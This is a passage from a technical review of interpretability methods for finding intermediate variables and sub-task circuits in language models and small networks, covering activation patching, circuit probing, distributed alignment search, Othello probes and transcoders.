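Mondorf and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign of some modularity, and suggest that the union may push the activations towards a state in which the network can do the new task. But the union can't be carrying out the two operations in sequence, because reversing and repeating a string, in either order, does not echo its last symbol. The gains might also come from the union's size, since it is a larger part of a network that can already echo. Comparing it with a random set of the same size would help test this. The last two rows are harder to reconcile with modularity, because those unions contain every component of a working circuit and still fail at its task. Either the added components or the new background averages interfere.

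### Two-step tasks in language models

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and then capitalising it, to study the individual steps in four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five examples that show only inputs and final outputs, such as "fast" and "Slow", followed by a new word. The model has to work out both steps from the examples.

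Their first method, context-masking, blocks attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. If the block starts at the first layer, the model cannot use the examples to identify the task. If it starts near the end, earlier layers have already extracted the necessary information, and the model answers correctly. If it starts in between, the model often gives an intermediate answer such as "slow". As the starting layer moves deeper, accuracy on the intermediate answer falls while accuracy on the final answer rises, so the two curves cross in an X. A model that learned the task as a single unit would go straight from useless answers to correct ones.

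The mask turns an intermediate value into an output, but only in a run where the instructions are cut off halfway, which never happens in normal use. An answer of "slow" shows that the model has picked up the antonym rule by that layer, but not that the uninterrupted model computes "slow" and then capitalises it. Yang and colleagues also distinguish learning a rule from applying it, and use the logit lens to study how the rule is applied. The intermediate answer ranks highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtakes it later. That fits a two-step process, although *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found many correct answers without this pattern.

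The second method, cross-task patching, asks whether the two-step task contains a reusable version of each step. The researchers average the residual stream at the last token over 100 two-step prompts. They then patch this average into a prompt that contains a new word and no examples, and check whether the model performs one step alone. The score for a step is

$$\frac{\text{best accuracy after patching} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with five examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

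where "best" means the layer at which the patch works best. A score of 1 means that the patch is worth as much as five examples of the step.

On six of the tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.66. Over all 15 tasks and four models, the average falls to about 0.55, and it hides large differences:

| Step tested alone | Two-step task behind the patch | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
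|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | choose last item, then uppercase | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Uppercase | antonym, then uppercase | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Antonym | choose adjective, then antonym | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Antonym | antonym, then uppercase | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| English to Spanish | antonym, then translate | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| English to Spanish | country of a landmark, then translate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

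The same step can score close to 1 in one task and close to 0 in another. This can't show that the models capitalise words in two different ways, because a patch that carries the entire task could produce the same difference. In the antonym-and-uppercase task, such a patch turns "fast" into "Slow", which counts as a failure for both steps. When the other step is choosing the last item, a one-word prompt leaves nothing to choose, so the entire task reduces to uppercase and the patch scores high almost automatically. The antonym scores of 0.83 to 0.92 in three of the models are more informative, because there the patch produced the antonym without the capital.

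Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose pairs of clearly different steps, which probably makes the X easier to see. They also tried context-masking on 69 longer instructions from TRACE, a benchmark of requests with several constraints. These requests have no single correct answer, so another language model graded the responses. Scores for the output format rose sharply when the mask started between layers 17 and 20. Scores for tone and for required content rose gradually, with no clear layer where the model took in the constraint. Context-masking locates a step only to a range of layers, and cross-task patching only to a whole residual stream, so neither identifies individual heads or neurons.

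### Specifying variable binding by its effects

Davies and colleagues searched for the individual heads and MLPs that carry out variable binding, which means keeping track of which value belongs to which name. They studied this sub-task as part of a longer computation. To complete x + y after reading x = 52 and y = 14, for example, a model needs to fetch 52 at some point, but it never outputs 52. The researchers hypothesised that some components of LLaMA-13B copy the value of x to the last token, where later layers combine it with y.

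They described these components by two desiderata, conditions on how the final answer should respond to patching:

- **Value dependence.** If the replacement activations come from a prompt with a different x, the answer should change to that prompt's answer.
- **Operation invariance.** If they come from a prompt with the same numbers but minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same.

Take 52 + 14 = 66 as the original problem. One replacement comes from 31 + 14 = 45 and the other from 52 − 14 = 38. Patching a component would have these effects:

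| Patched component carries | Replacement from 31 + 14 | Replacement from 52 − 14 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 45 | 66 |
| y | 66 | 66 |
| the operation | 66 | 38 |
| the final answer | 45 | 38 |

Only a component that carries x gives 45 and 66, as the desiderata require. Researchers can work out the expected answers with arithmetic, so they don't need to read x inside the network or know how the network stores it.

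They considered 1,640 components, made up of 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLPs, and gave each a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. During a run, the component's contribution at the last token becomes

$$w_i v_i + (1 - w_i)\, v_i^{\text{alt}}$$

where $v_i$ is its normal value and $v_i^{\text{alt}}$ its value on the other prompt. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone and a weight of 0 patches it fully. The weights minimise

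$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}(w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{operation}}(w) + \lambda R(w)$$

The first two terms are averages over prompt pairs, and both use the difference between the logit of the original answer and the logit of the other prompt's answer. The value term rewards the other prompt's answer, while the operation term rewards the original one. $R$ penalises patching many components. After training, the researchers rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which usually made little difference.

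With both desiderata, the mask selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP. With value dependence alone, it selected ten MLPs, all but one of them in layers 27 to 36 of 40. The probable reason is in the last row of the table above. Components that write the finished answer satisfy the value condition just as well as components that fetch x, and only the operation condition excludes them. Davies and colleagues measured how often each mask produced the intended answer on new problems:

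| Components patched | x changes (+ and −) | Operation changes (+ and −) | x changes (×) | Operation changes (+ and ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten chosen by value dependence alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten chosen by both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

The multiplication columns are the best evidence in the study, because the mask was trained only on addition and subtraction, yet the same ten components controlled x in multiplication problems. This suggests that several computations share a step.

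The test has limitations, though. The researchers scored only the first digit of each answer and used 90 problems for training and 90 for testing. If y is the same in both prompts of a pair, as in the example above, a component that carries x and y together satisfies both desiderata. A third desideratum in which only y changes would exclude it, and the researchers note that other desiderata are possible. The one MLP in the final set, in layer 27, was also selected using value dependence alone, so it may be doing something closer to the arithmetic. The accuracies were measured for the ten components as a group, so they provide little information about any one head.

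The quality of the result depends on the desiderata, which come from the researcher's hypothesis. A mask trained with one condition had 93% accuracy but picked out the wrong step, and only the additional condition revealed the mistake. Circuit probing, which the next section covers, trains a mask on labels for the intermediate variable instead of on changes in the final answer.

### Heads that attend to the right token

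A search could use less compute by skipping the interventions and looking for heads that attend to the relevant value. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this on three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. One task was variable binding in sentences such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the last token to the correct city, then replaced their outputs with averages. He did the same with random heads from the same layers and with heads that mainly attend to the previous token.

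| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Five heads chosen by attention to the city | +37.4 points | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

In Pythia, the heads that appeared to do the binding were harming it. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the prompt, a common default for heads in language models, and Xu argues that the signal they add competes with the real computation. He excluded heads of this type and picked five others, and ablating those five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

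Part of the improvement may have little to do with binding. Before ablation, Pythia scored the right city above the wrong one in 73.2% of prompts but ranked it first in only 49.0%, so in about a quarter of prompts the right city beat the wrong one but lost to some other word. Ablation could have helped by suppressing those other words. But it also increased the right city's logit lead over the wrong one, from 0.39 to about 1.43.

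Excluding heads that mainly attend to the first token worked for Pythia but failed in OLMo, where it left a set with almost no effect on accuracy. All five of OLMo's selected heads mainly attend to the first token, but when Xu ablated them singly, he found that three helped the task, one hurt it, and one made almost no difference. He therefore recommends ablating heads one at a time. This is a sensible check, but single effects don't always add up. In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, for a total of at least 65, but removing all five together raised it by 37.4. Xu also points out that Pythia's variable binding is his only clear case of heads that interfere with the task.

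The previous-token heads show another limit of relying on the final answer. Removing them does the most damage in OLMo and OLMoE, but they may supply basic information about word order to the binding step rather than bind names to cities themselves. In OLMoE, removing the same kind of head raises accuracy on the indirect-object task by 26 points. The effect of removing these heads therefore varies with the task and doesn't identify the step they perform.

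### Subspaces where no neuron is specialised

Neurons and heads can also be the wrong units for a sub-task. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, a + b lay along one direction and c along another, and neither neuron held the sum. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for similar separations in larger networks.

Their method multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix $Q$ and divides the result into one block for task A, one for task B and a remainder. They compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can separate the tasks only if they use different neurons. A rotation can separate them along directions that combine several neurons. A general invertible matrix also allows directions that aren't at right angles.

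The search needs a lot of information about the tasks. For recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a hidden state forward, Saha and colleagues supplied the task label and correct outputs for each trial. They trained $Q$ together with two simple readouts, one to produce task A's outputs from the first block and the other to produce task B's from the second. For vision and language models, they supplied pairs of inputs that match in one respect and differ in another, such as the same scene in two painting styles or two sentences with the same grammar and different meanings. The method can therefore show whether two known functions are separable, but it does not identify what a network's sub-tasks are.

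In the recurrent networks, they then removed one block at a time while the network ran. Their index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. If removing block A lowers accuracy by 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing block B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 5 on task A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. They tested a network of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks, such as pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the version with tanh units, which give smooth outputs between −1 and 1, choosing separate neurons gave an index of 0.00, rotation gave 0.37, and an invertible matrix gave 0.47.

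A flexible enough matrix might separate anything. Controls for this used a different network, which judges either the motion or the colour of a display. The average index was 0.26 with the true targets, 0.01 with shuffled targets, and below 0.001 for random matrices that stretched the space just as much. These results make it unlikely that the method itself creates the separation.

The evidence is weaker for vision and language models, because the researchers only checked whether inputs with the same property lay close together in the right subspace. They didn't remove the subspaces and measure what the model could no longer do. In one vision model, images in the same style were 16 times as common among an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace, compared with 1.1 times when the matrix could only reorder neurons. This shows that the information can be separated,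 but not whether the model uses it that way. In the motion-and-colour network, a single direction predicted the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace instead lowered accuracy by about 39 points on motion judgements and under 4 on colour.

For sub-tasks, the most relevant result is the failure to separate comparing two stimuli from making the same comparison after a delay. The index was zero in the tanh networks and at most 0.052 in networks that used softplus units instead. This is expected if the delayed task contains the immediate one, because removing the comparison should then damage both. The index requires each task to still work without the other's components, so it can't isolate a step that both tasks need. A one-sided test would suit this case better, by looking for a subspace whose removal impairs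 the delayed comparison but not the immediate one.

### Is a step alone the same as a step inside a task?

A network might use different components for a step on its own than for the same step within a longer task. A transformer runs its layers in order, once per token. A model that only has to name an antonym can finish in its last layer, but if it also has to capitalise the antonym, it must find the word early enough for later layers to change it. A component near the end that finds antonyms in the short task therefore can't supply the capitalisation step at the same token. The result of a step on its own also has to end as a score for an output token, while within a longer task it can take any form that later components can read.

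The evidence for shared components comes mainly from ten components that Davies and colleagues found, which carried over from addition and subtraction to multiplication. But those components were never part of a separate task, so the result shows that three similar computations share a step but doesn't show what the model does when asked for x alone. The delayed comparison in the recurrent networks is also consistent with sharing, although an index near zero could also mean that the search failed. The patching results of Yang and colleagues address the question most directly. The high antonym scores suggest that some two-step tasks contain a usable version of the single step. The low scores aren't clear evidence against sharing, because a patch that carries both steps would also fail the test.

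The string-editing network looks like the best place to test whether a network uses the same components for an operation alone and nested, since it can do both. However, each dataset that Mondorf and colleagues used to find and test circuits contained only one operation, either alone or nested within itself. A more direct experiment would use a mixed prompt such as "reverse swap A B C D", where the network should swap the outer symbols and then reverse the string, which gives A C B D. The researcher would patch the circuit found on swap prompts with values from "reverse copy A B C D". If the network swaps with the same components in both settings, the output should become D C B A.

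Even this test could be hard to interpret. The swap and reverse circuits share about 60% of the smaller one, so the patch would alter many components that the reversal needs. If the output were garbled, the network might have used other components to swap the symbols, or the patch might have broken the reversal.

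## Circuit probing: a proposed variable with labels but no output

Researchers can look for components that respond alike to inputs with the same intermediate result, instead of judging components by their effect on the final answer. Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick developed this idea in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023). A researcher proposes an intermediate variable and labels every input with the variable's correct value. If the variable is the sum in (a + b) × c, inputs with 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both get the label 5. Circuit probing then looks for a part of the network whose output is similar for these two inputs and different for inputs with other sums.

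### Grouping outputs by label

The search covers one attention block or MLP at a time and leaves the network's weights frozen. It learns a mask $m$ with one entry per neuron, which here means one column of the block's weight matrices. An entry of 1 keeps the neuron and an entry of 0 deletes it. Let $v_i$ be the vector that the masked block adds to the residual stream on input $i$, and $y_i$ the label of that input. For a batch of $N$ inputs, training minimises

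$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\cos(v_i,v_k)}}\;+\;\lambda\sum_r m_r$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The fraction is therefore large when the output for an input is similar to the outputs for other inputs with the same label and different from the rest. The second term again penalises large circuits.

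Take the four inputs 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, of which two have the label 5 and two have the label 3. The fraction is the same for all four inputs in each of these cases:

| Output of the masked block | Fraction |
|---|---|
| One direction for a sum of 5, the opposite for a sum of 3 | 0.79 |
| The same direction for all four | 0.33 |
| One direction for a = 1, the opposite for a = 2 | 0.11 |

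The formula uses labels only to check whether two inputs have the same label. Replacing the label 5 with "red" and 3 with "blue" would change nothing, and the formula doesn't specify a direction for either label's outputs. Researchers therefore need to know only which inputs have the same sum, not how the network encodes it.

The search would still miss some encodings. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so if a block stored the sum as the length of a vector in one fixed direction, the cosine between any two of its outputs would be the same. A mask also can't combine neurons into new directions. In the two-neuron network from earlier, both u and v change with c, so keeping one or both doesn't isolate a + b.

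After training, Lepori and colleagues test the circuit in two ways. They pick one output vector per label at random and give each new input the label of the nearest vector. If these labels are correct, the circuit's outputs group by the variable. They then invert the mask, which deletes the circuit and keeps the rest of the block, and check whether the network's final answers change. This shows what the network does without the variable only if the circuit computes nothing else, which they concede is unlikely to be completely true.

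### Three arithmetic tasks

For their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. Because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), the network could square the inputs and subtract, or multiply the sum by the difference. The results for its attention block clearly favour squaring:

| Proposed variable | Circuit probing accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Size of circuit | Task accuracy after ablation |
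|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 100% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 100% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ablation results are weaker evidence than they look, since deleting any half of the only attention block might ruin the network. The empty circuits are more informative, because the size penalty removes every neuron when no choice of neurons groups the outputs by a + b. Retraining also suggested that the network computes a² but not a + b, since it learned to output a² faster than a new network did, but learned a + b more slowly.

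A linear probe would have been enough for that task, but not for a² + b modulo 113. On this task the network showed grokking, memorising its training examples long before it could answer new ones. A linear probe could read a² almost from the start of training. Circuit probing found the variable gradually, passing 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network's accuracy on new inputs became nearly perfect only by epoch 17,500. Linear and nonlinear probes also read b², which the task doesn't need, with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, which is almost no evidence that the network computes b². Apart from 0, each square modulo 113 comes from exactly two numbers, such as 2 and 111, and the classifier has an example of only one of them, so a block that only identifies b would score about 50%.

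However, ablating the supposed b² circuit also destroyed the network's performance. Anyone who looked only at the ablation would have concluded that the network uses b². Ablating a circuit gives evidence about a variable only if the circuit's outputs group by that variable.

In another experiment, one network learned two tasks. Task 1 depends on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and task 2 on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. Lepori and colleagues ablated the circuit for each variable and measured accuracy on both tasks:

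| Ablated circuit | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a modulo 29, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a modulo 29, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b modulo 31, found on task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c modulo 23, found on task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

This is what we'd expect if the tasks share the step that reduces a and have separate steps for b and c. The separation is partial. The circuits for b and c overlap almost completely in the attention block's output matrix, so the researchers ablated only the matrix where the circuits differ. Amnesic probing, which erases all linearly readable information about a variable from the activations, didn't reveal this structure because it reduced accuracy on both tasks to between 2% and 5%, whichever variable the researchers erased.

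### Singular and plural in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues then tried circuit probing on GPT-2 Small and Medium. The proposed variable is whether the subject is singular or plural. A model that continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to use the number of "keys" and ignore "cabinet". They trained each mask on 2,000 examples, at the last token before the verb, and tested it on 1,000. They counted an answer as correct if whichever of "is" and "are" agrees with the subject had the higher logit.

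In GPT-2 Small, ablating the circuit in the attention block of layer 6 reduced accuracy the most. The drop was substantial, including on sentences with two distracting nouns, although the training sentences had only one. Ablating equally large random sets of neurons outside the circuit did not reduce accuracy. The model's other predictions stayed sensible after the circuit was ablated. Its 15 most likely continuations of "The surgeons behind the dancer" included "are" before the ablation and "is" after it.

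For reflexive pronouns, as in "the consultants injured themselves", circuit probing found a circuit in the same attention block as for verbs. The two circuits hardly overlap, even though both variables are whether a noun is singular or plural, so different circuits can compute variables that have the same labels.

In another experiment, the researchers ran circuit probing on the last noun in phrases such as "the farmer near the parents", with that noun's grammatical number as the label. They found a circuit in the first MLP, and ablating it reduced verb agreement nearly to chance, even though the verb has to agree with "farmer", not "parents". So the first MLP probably works out the number of any noun, and the attention block in layer 6 later uses the subject's number to choose the verb. Linear probes couldn't have shown where this happens, because they read the number with near-perfect accuracy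 from the early layers onwards.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuit probing found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in the attention block of layer 7, but none for verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. A search that ablates one block at a time would miss this. They warn that the method can't yet show that a network doesn't carry out a computation. It also can't replace one value of a variable with another, because it is unknown how several circuits in a block combine into one output.

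*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists circuit probing among the methods that automate parts of circuit discovery. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual circuit discovery methods average over a dataset and return one circuit, without checking whether the network handles all the examples the same way. Circuit probing has a similar weakness, because one mask has to work for every input. If GPT-2 found the subject differently in short and long sentences, a single mask could mix the two mechanisms or miss one.

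### Values that a probe can read but the network doesn't use

A linear probe can read b² from a network that never squares b. If the activations identify b, the probe can learn the square of each value and so do the squaring itself. Mueller and colleagues note that early probing studies lacked consistent baselines and often didn't verify their claims with interventions.

Merin has since developed stricter tests for proposed variables. The first compares a probe that reads a + b from the network's activations with one that receives only separate codes for a and b. If the probe on the activations does better, the network has combined the inputs, but it might not have added them. In one case, just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result, probes could read four random functions of the two operands with at least 99% accuracy, and the sum was no easier to read.

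Merin therefore also changes the operation. In one version of a problem, Maya's friend gives her more stickers, and in the other, the friend takes some away. If the model carries out this step, the sum should account for more of the variation in its activations in the first version, and the difference should account for more in the second. Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times per token, passed this test. But the signal accounted for under 1% of the variation that remained after he removed copies of the inputs and the answer. When he replaced the signal with one from another problem, the answer changed as predicted in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model uses the signal.

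Whether a network uses a value can also depend on the token position. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to find the country but never writes it. At the last token, a simple classifier identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But replacing all activations there with those from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect through layer 20. At the city's own token, replacing only the directions that encode the country changed the answer to the other capital in 79% of pairs. The country was easy to read at both tokens, but the model didn't seem to use it at the last one.

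A probe may be able to read a sub-answer that the model doesn't store as a separate value. Merin also tested problems such as b = 2 + 3, a = 4 + b, which Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without writing out b. A probe at the last prompt token read b with up to 58% accuracy, against 20% for guessing the most common value. To test whether the model carries b forward, he replaced all activations at the five positions between b's equation and the token before the answer with those from a second problem. The two problems had the same answer but different values of b and of the other number, so if the model carried b forward, the replacement would produce an answer that neither problem has. This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when he replaced the activations at the token of the operand that differed. The model therefore doesn't seem to carry b as a separate value past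 b's equation, though it might carry something that combines b with the other number, such as the final answer.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable by testing whether the network uses it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal model, a small program with the proposed intermediate variables. The program predicts how the final answer should change when one variable takes its value from another input. DAS then looks for a subspace of the activations (a set of directions) where patching in values from that other input produces the predicted change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis.

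Their simplest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose we propose that $h_1$ carries $x_1$. On the input (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), they have 0.60 and 1.28. If we run (0, 1) with $h_1$ from (1, 1), the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The proposal predicts "true", since both inputs should now count as 1.

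But the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, replace the first coordinate and rotate it forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted. The variable lies along a direction that combines both neurons.

In larger networks, DAS learns the rotation $R$ by gradient descent. If $h$ holds the activations on one input and $h'$ those on another, the patched activations are

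$$R^{-1}\big(P R h' + (I-P) R h\big)$$

where $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $I - P$ keeps the others. Training adjusts $R$, and nothing in the network itself, until the final output matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. In our two-neuron network for (a + b) × c, a 45-degree rotation would separate the sum from c.

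DAS therefore needs more information than circuit probing, since the researcher has to predict the final answer after each swap. Lepori and colleagues argue that this is impossible for most real tasks, such as language modelling, because nobody can write down the complete causal model. They could write one for a² − b², so they ran boundless DAS on that task. This version of DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. It scored 98% for a² and 99% for −b², but 1% for a + b and a − b, which agrees with the circuit probing results.

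Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four objects and compares them in two pairs. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both true. They proposed one variable per pair, recording whether its two objects are equal. DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training data. In a separate check on a random network, DAS could raise its score above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so a high score needs to be compared with the score on a random network.

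Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which sub-task the network carries out. In another test, the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The proposed variable was whether the word in the first sentence ("taxi") implies the word that replaces it ("car"). DAS scored 1.00, but the subspace it found could be split into two parts that identified the two words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace probably held the two words, not the relation between them. A component that holds a and b separately can likewise be mistaken for one that holds their sum. By contrast, the equality variable in the other network could not be split this way.

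### Patching between problems with equal and different results

Researchers can also use labels to choose which values to patch, without learning a mask or a rotation. A preliminary experiment did this with a model based on Llama 3.2 1B. The model was trained with CODI, a method that teaches models to reason in a sequence of six vectors before answering, instead of writing out the steps. In a typical problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then every member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24.

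The logit lens showed the first intermediate result at the third vector and the second at the fifth. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers replaced each vector with an average over other problems:

| Replaced vector | Average over problems with the same intermediate results | Average over problems with different intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| Third or fifth | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy falls notably |
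| Any other | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy unchanged |

The comparison between equal and different results makes this convincing. If vectors from other problems simply disrupted the model, both averages should have lowered accuracy. When the researchers replaced the fifth vector with averages for specific values, the model gave the expected new answer much more often than it did with random vectors, though still not very often. The original numbers were still in the prompt, and the model can work out part of the answer directly from them.

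When the researchers used averaging to remove information about the numbers in the prompt, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Using average vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked about as well, which suggests that the model uses little from the vectors besides those results.

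The researchers had unusually good reason to expect these variables, because the model also learned from written solutions, most of which contained the intermediate results. Training pushed its hidden reasoning towards the written version. A model trained without such solutions might divide the problem differently. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also starts from proposed steps in a CODI model and probes for the current state, the next state, the final answer and each input.

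### A wrong proposal about Othello

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer using only the lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. To test whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty.

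Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, but nonlinear probes reached 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board. They then changed the activations until the probe's output was a different board. The network predicted moves that were legal on the new board, which confirmed that it used this representation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes now reached 99.6% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found 99.5%.

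The first labels failed because the representation of each colour switches every turn, so no single direction can separate black from white throughout a game. A nonlinear probe can recover the colours by taking into account whose turn it is.

With the wrong labels, circuit probing could completely fail to find a circuit that represents the board. Suppose a circuit had one output direction for "mine" and the opposite one for "yours". If half the inputs came from Black's turns and half from White's, two inputs labelled "black" would have opposite outputs as often as matching ones. The fraction in the loss would then be about as low as for a block that ignores the board, and the size penalty would favour an empty circuit.

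The original proposal had some value because its nonlinear probe found information that the network uses, but it made the representation seem more complicated than it is. Li and colleagues needed repeated gradient steps to change how the network represented a square, while Nanda and colleagues only added one direction to the activations at each layer. The simpler edit left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted legal moves, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit.

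Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped, a variable that neither board description includes. Changing it affected the network's predictions. The corrected board also doesn't fully explain how the network works. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions in the endgame, so the network may use the board alongside simpler rules that don't need every square.

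## Tracing back from an internal feature

Researchers at first misread the Othello network because they had to choose labels before they knew what it represented. They can avoid choosing labels first by training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which learns features without labels, and then using one feature's activation as the target of an attribution. They can compute this activation on any input without knowing its correct value. They still have to work out what the feature means, but the components that drive it can help with that.

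### How one feature drives another

A feature in an early layer can affect a later one through the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLPs. The residual stream only adds, so its contribution is easy to calculate. MLPs are harder, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, and a typical sparse autoencoder feature combines a very large number of neurons. The gradient through an MLP therefore changes from one input to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one input. Patching on that input doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

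They avoid the problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines what activates it. It also has a decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $z_i$. Its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

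$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Suppose $d_i$ is (1, 2) and $e_j$ is (3, −1). Their dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so feature $i$ adds 4 to the input of feature $j$ on a prompt where its activation is 4, and 2 on a prompt where its activation is 2. The factor of 1 is the same on every prompt because it comes from the transcoders' weights.

The contribution can also pass through an attention head, from token $q$ to token $p$. The share of attention $A_{pq}$ depends on the input in a nonlinear way, so researchers freeze it at the value it has on the prompt. The head then only multiplies by constants, and the contribution becomes

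$$z_i\,A_{pq}\,\big(e_j \cdot W_O W_V d_i\big)$$

The input to feature $j$ is the sum of all the contributions to it, plus a constant. If this input is negative, the feature's activation is zero, so the influence is linear only up to each feature's input. A chain of several features may therefore respond nonlinearly to a change at its start.

Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

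### Brackets, repeated text and citations in GPT-2 small

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced circuits back from intermediate features in GPT-2 small. They trained transcoders on the MLPs and sparse autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs. One feature in the second attention layer is active on tokens inside square brackets, and more active when the brackets are nested. GPT-2 never has to output whether a token is inside brackets, but it probably needs to represent this, for instance to close the bracket at the right time.

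Ge and colleagues used this feature as the target on inputs such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The largest positive contribution came from an earlier MLP feature that responds to opening brackets:

| Token | Contribution of the opening-bracket feature, as a share of the target's activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 104.1% |
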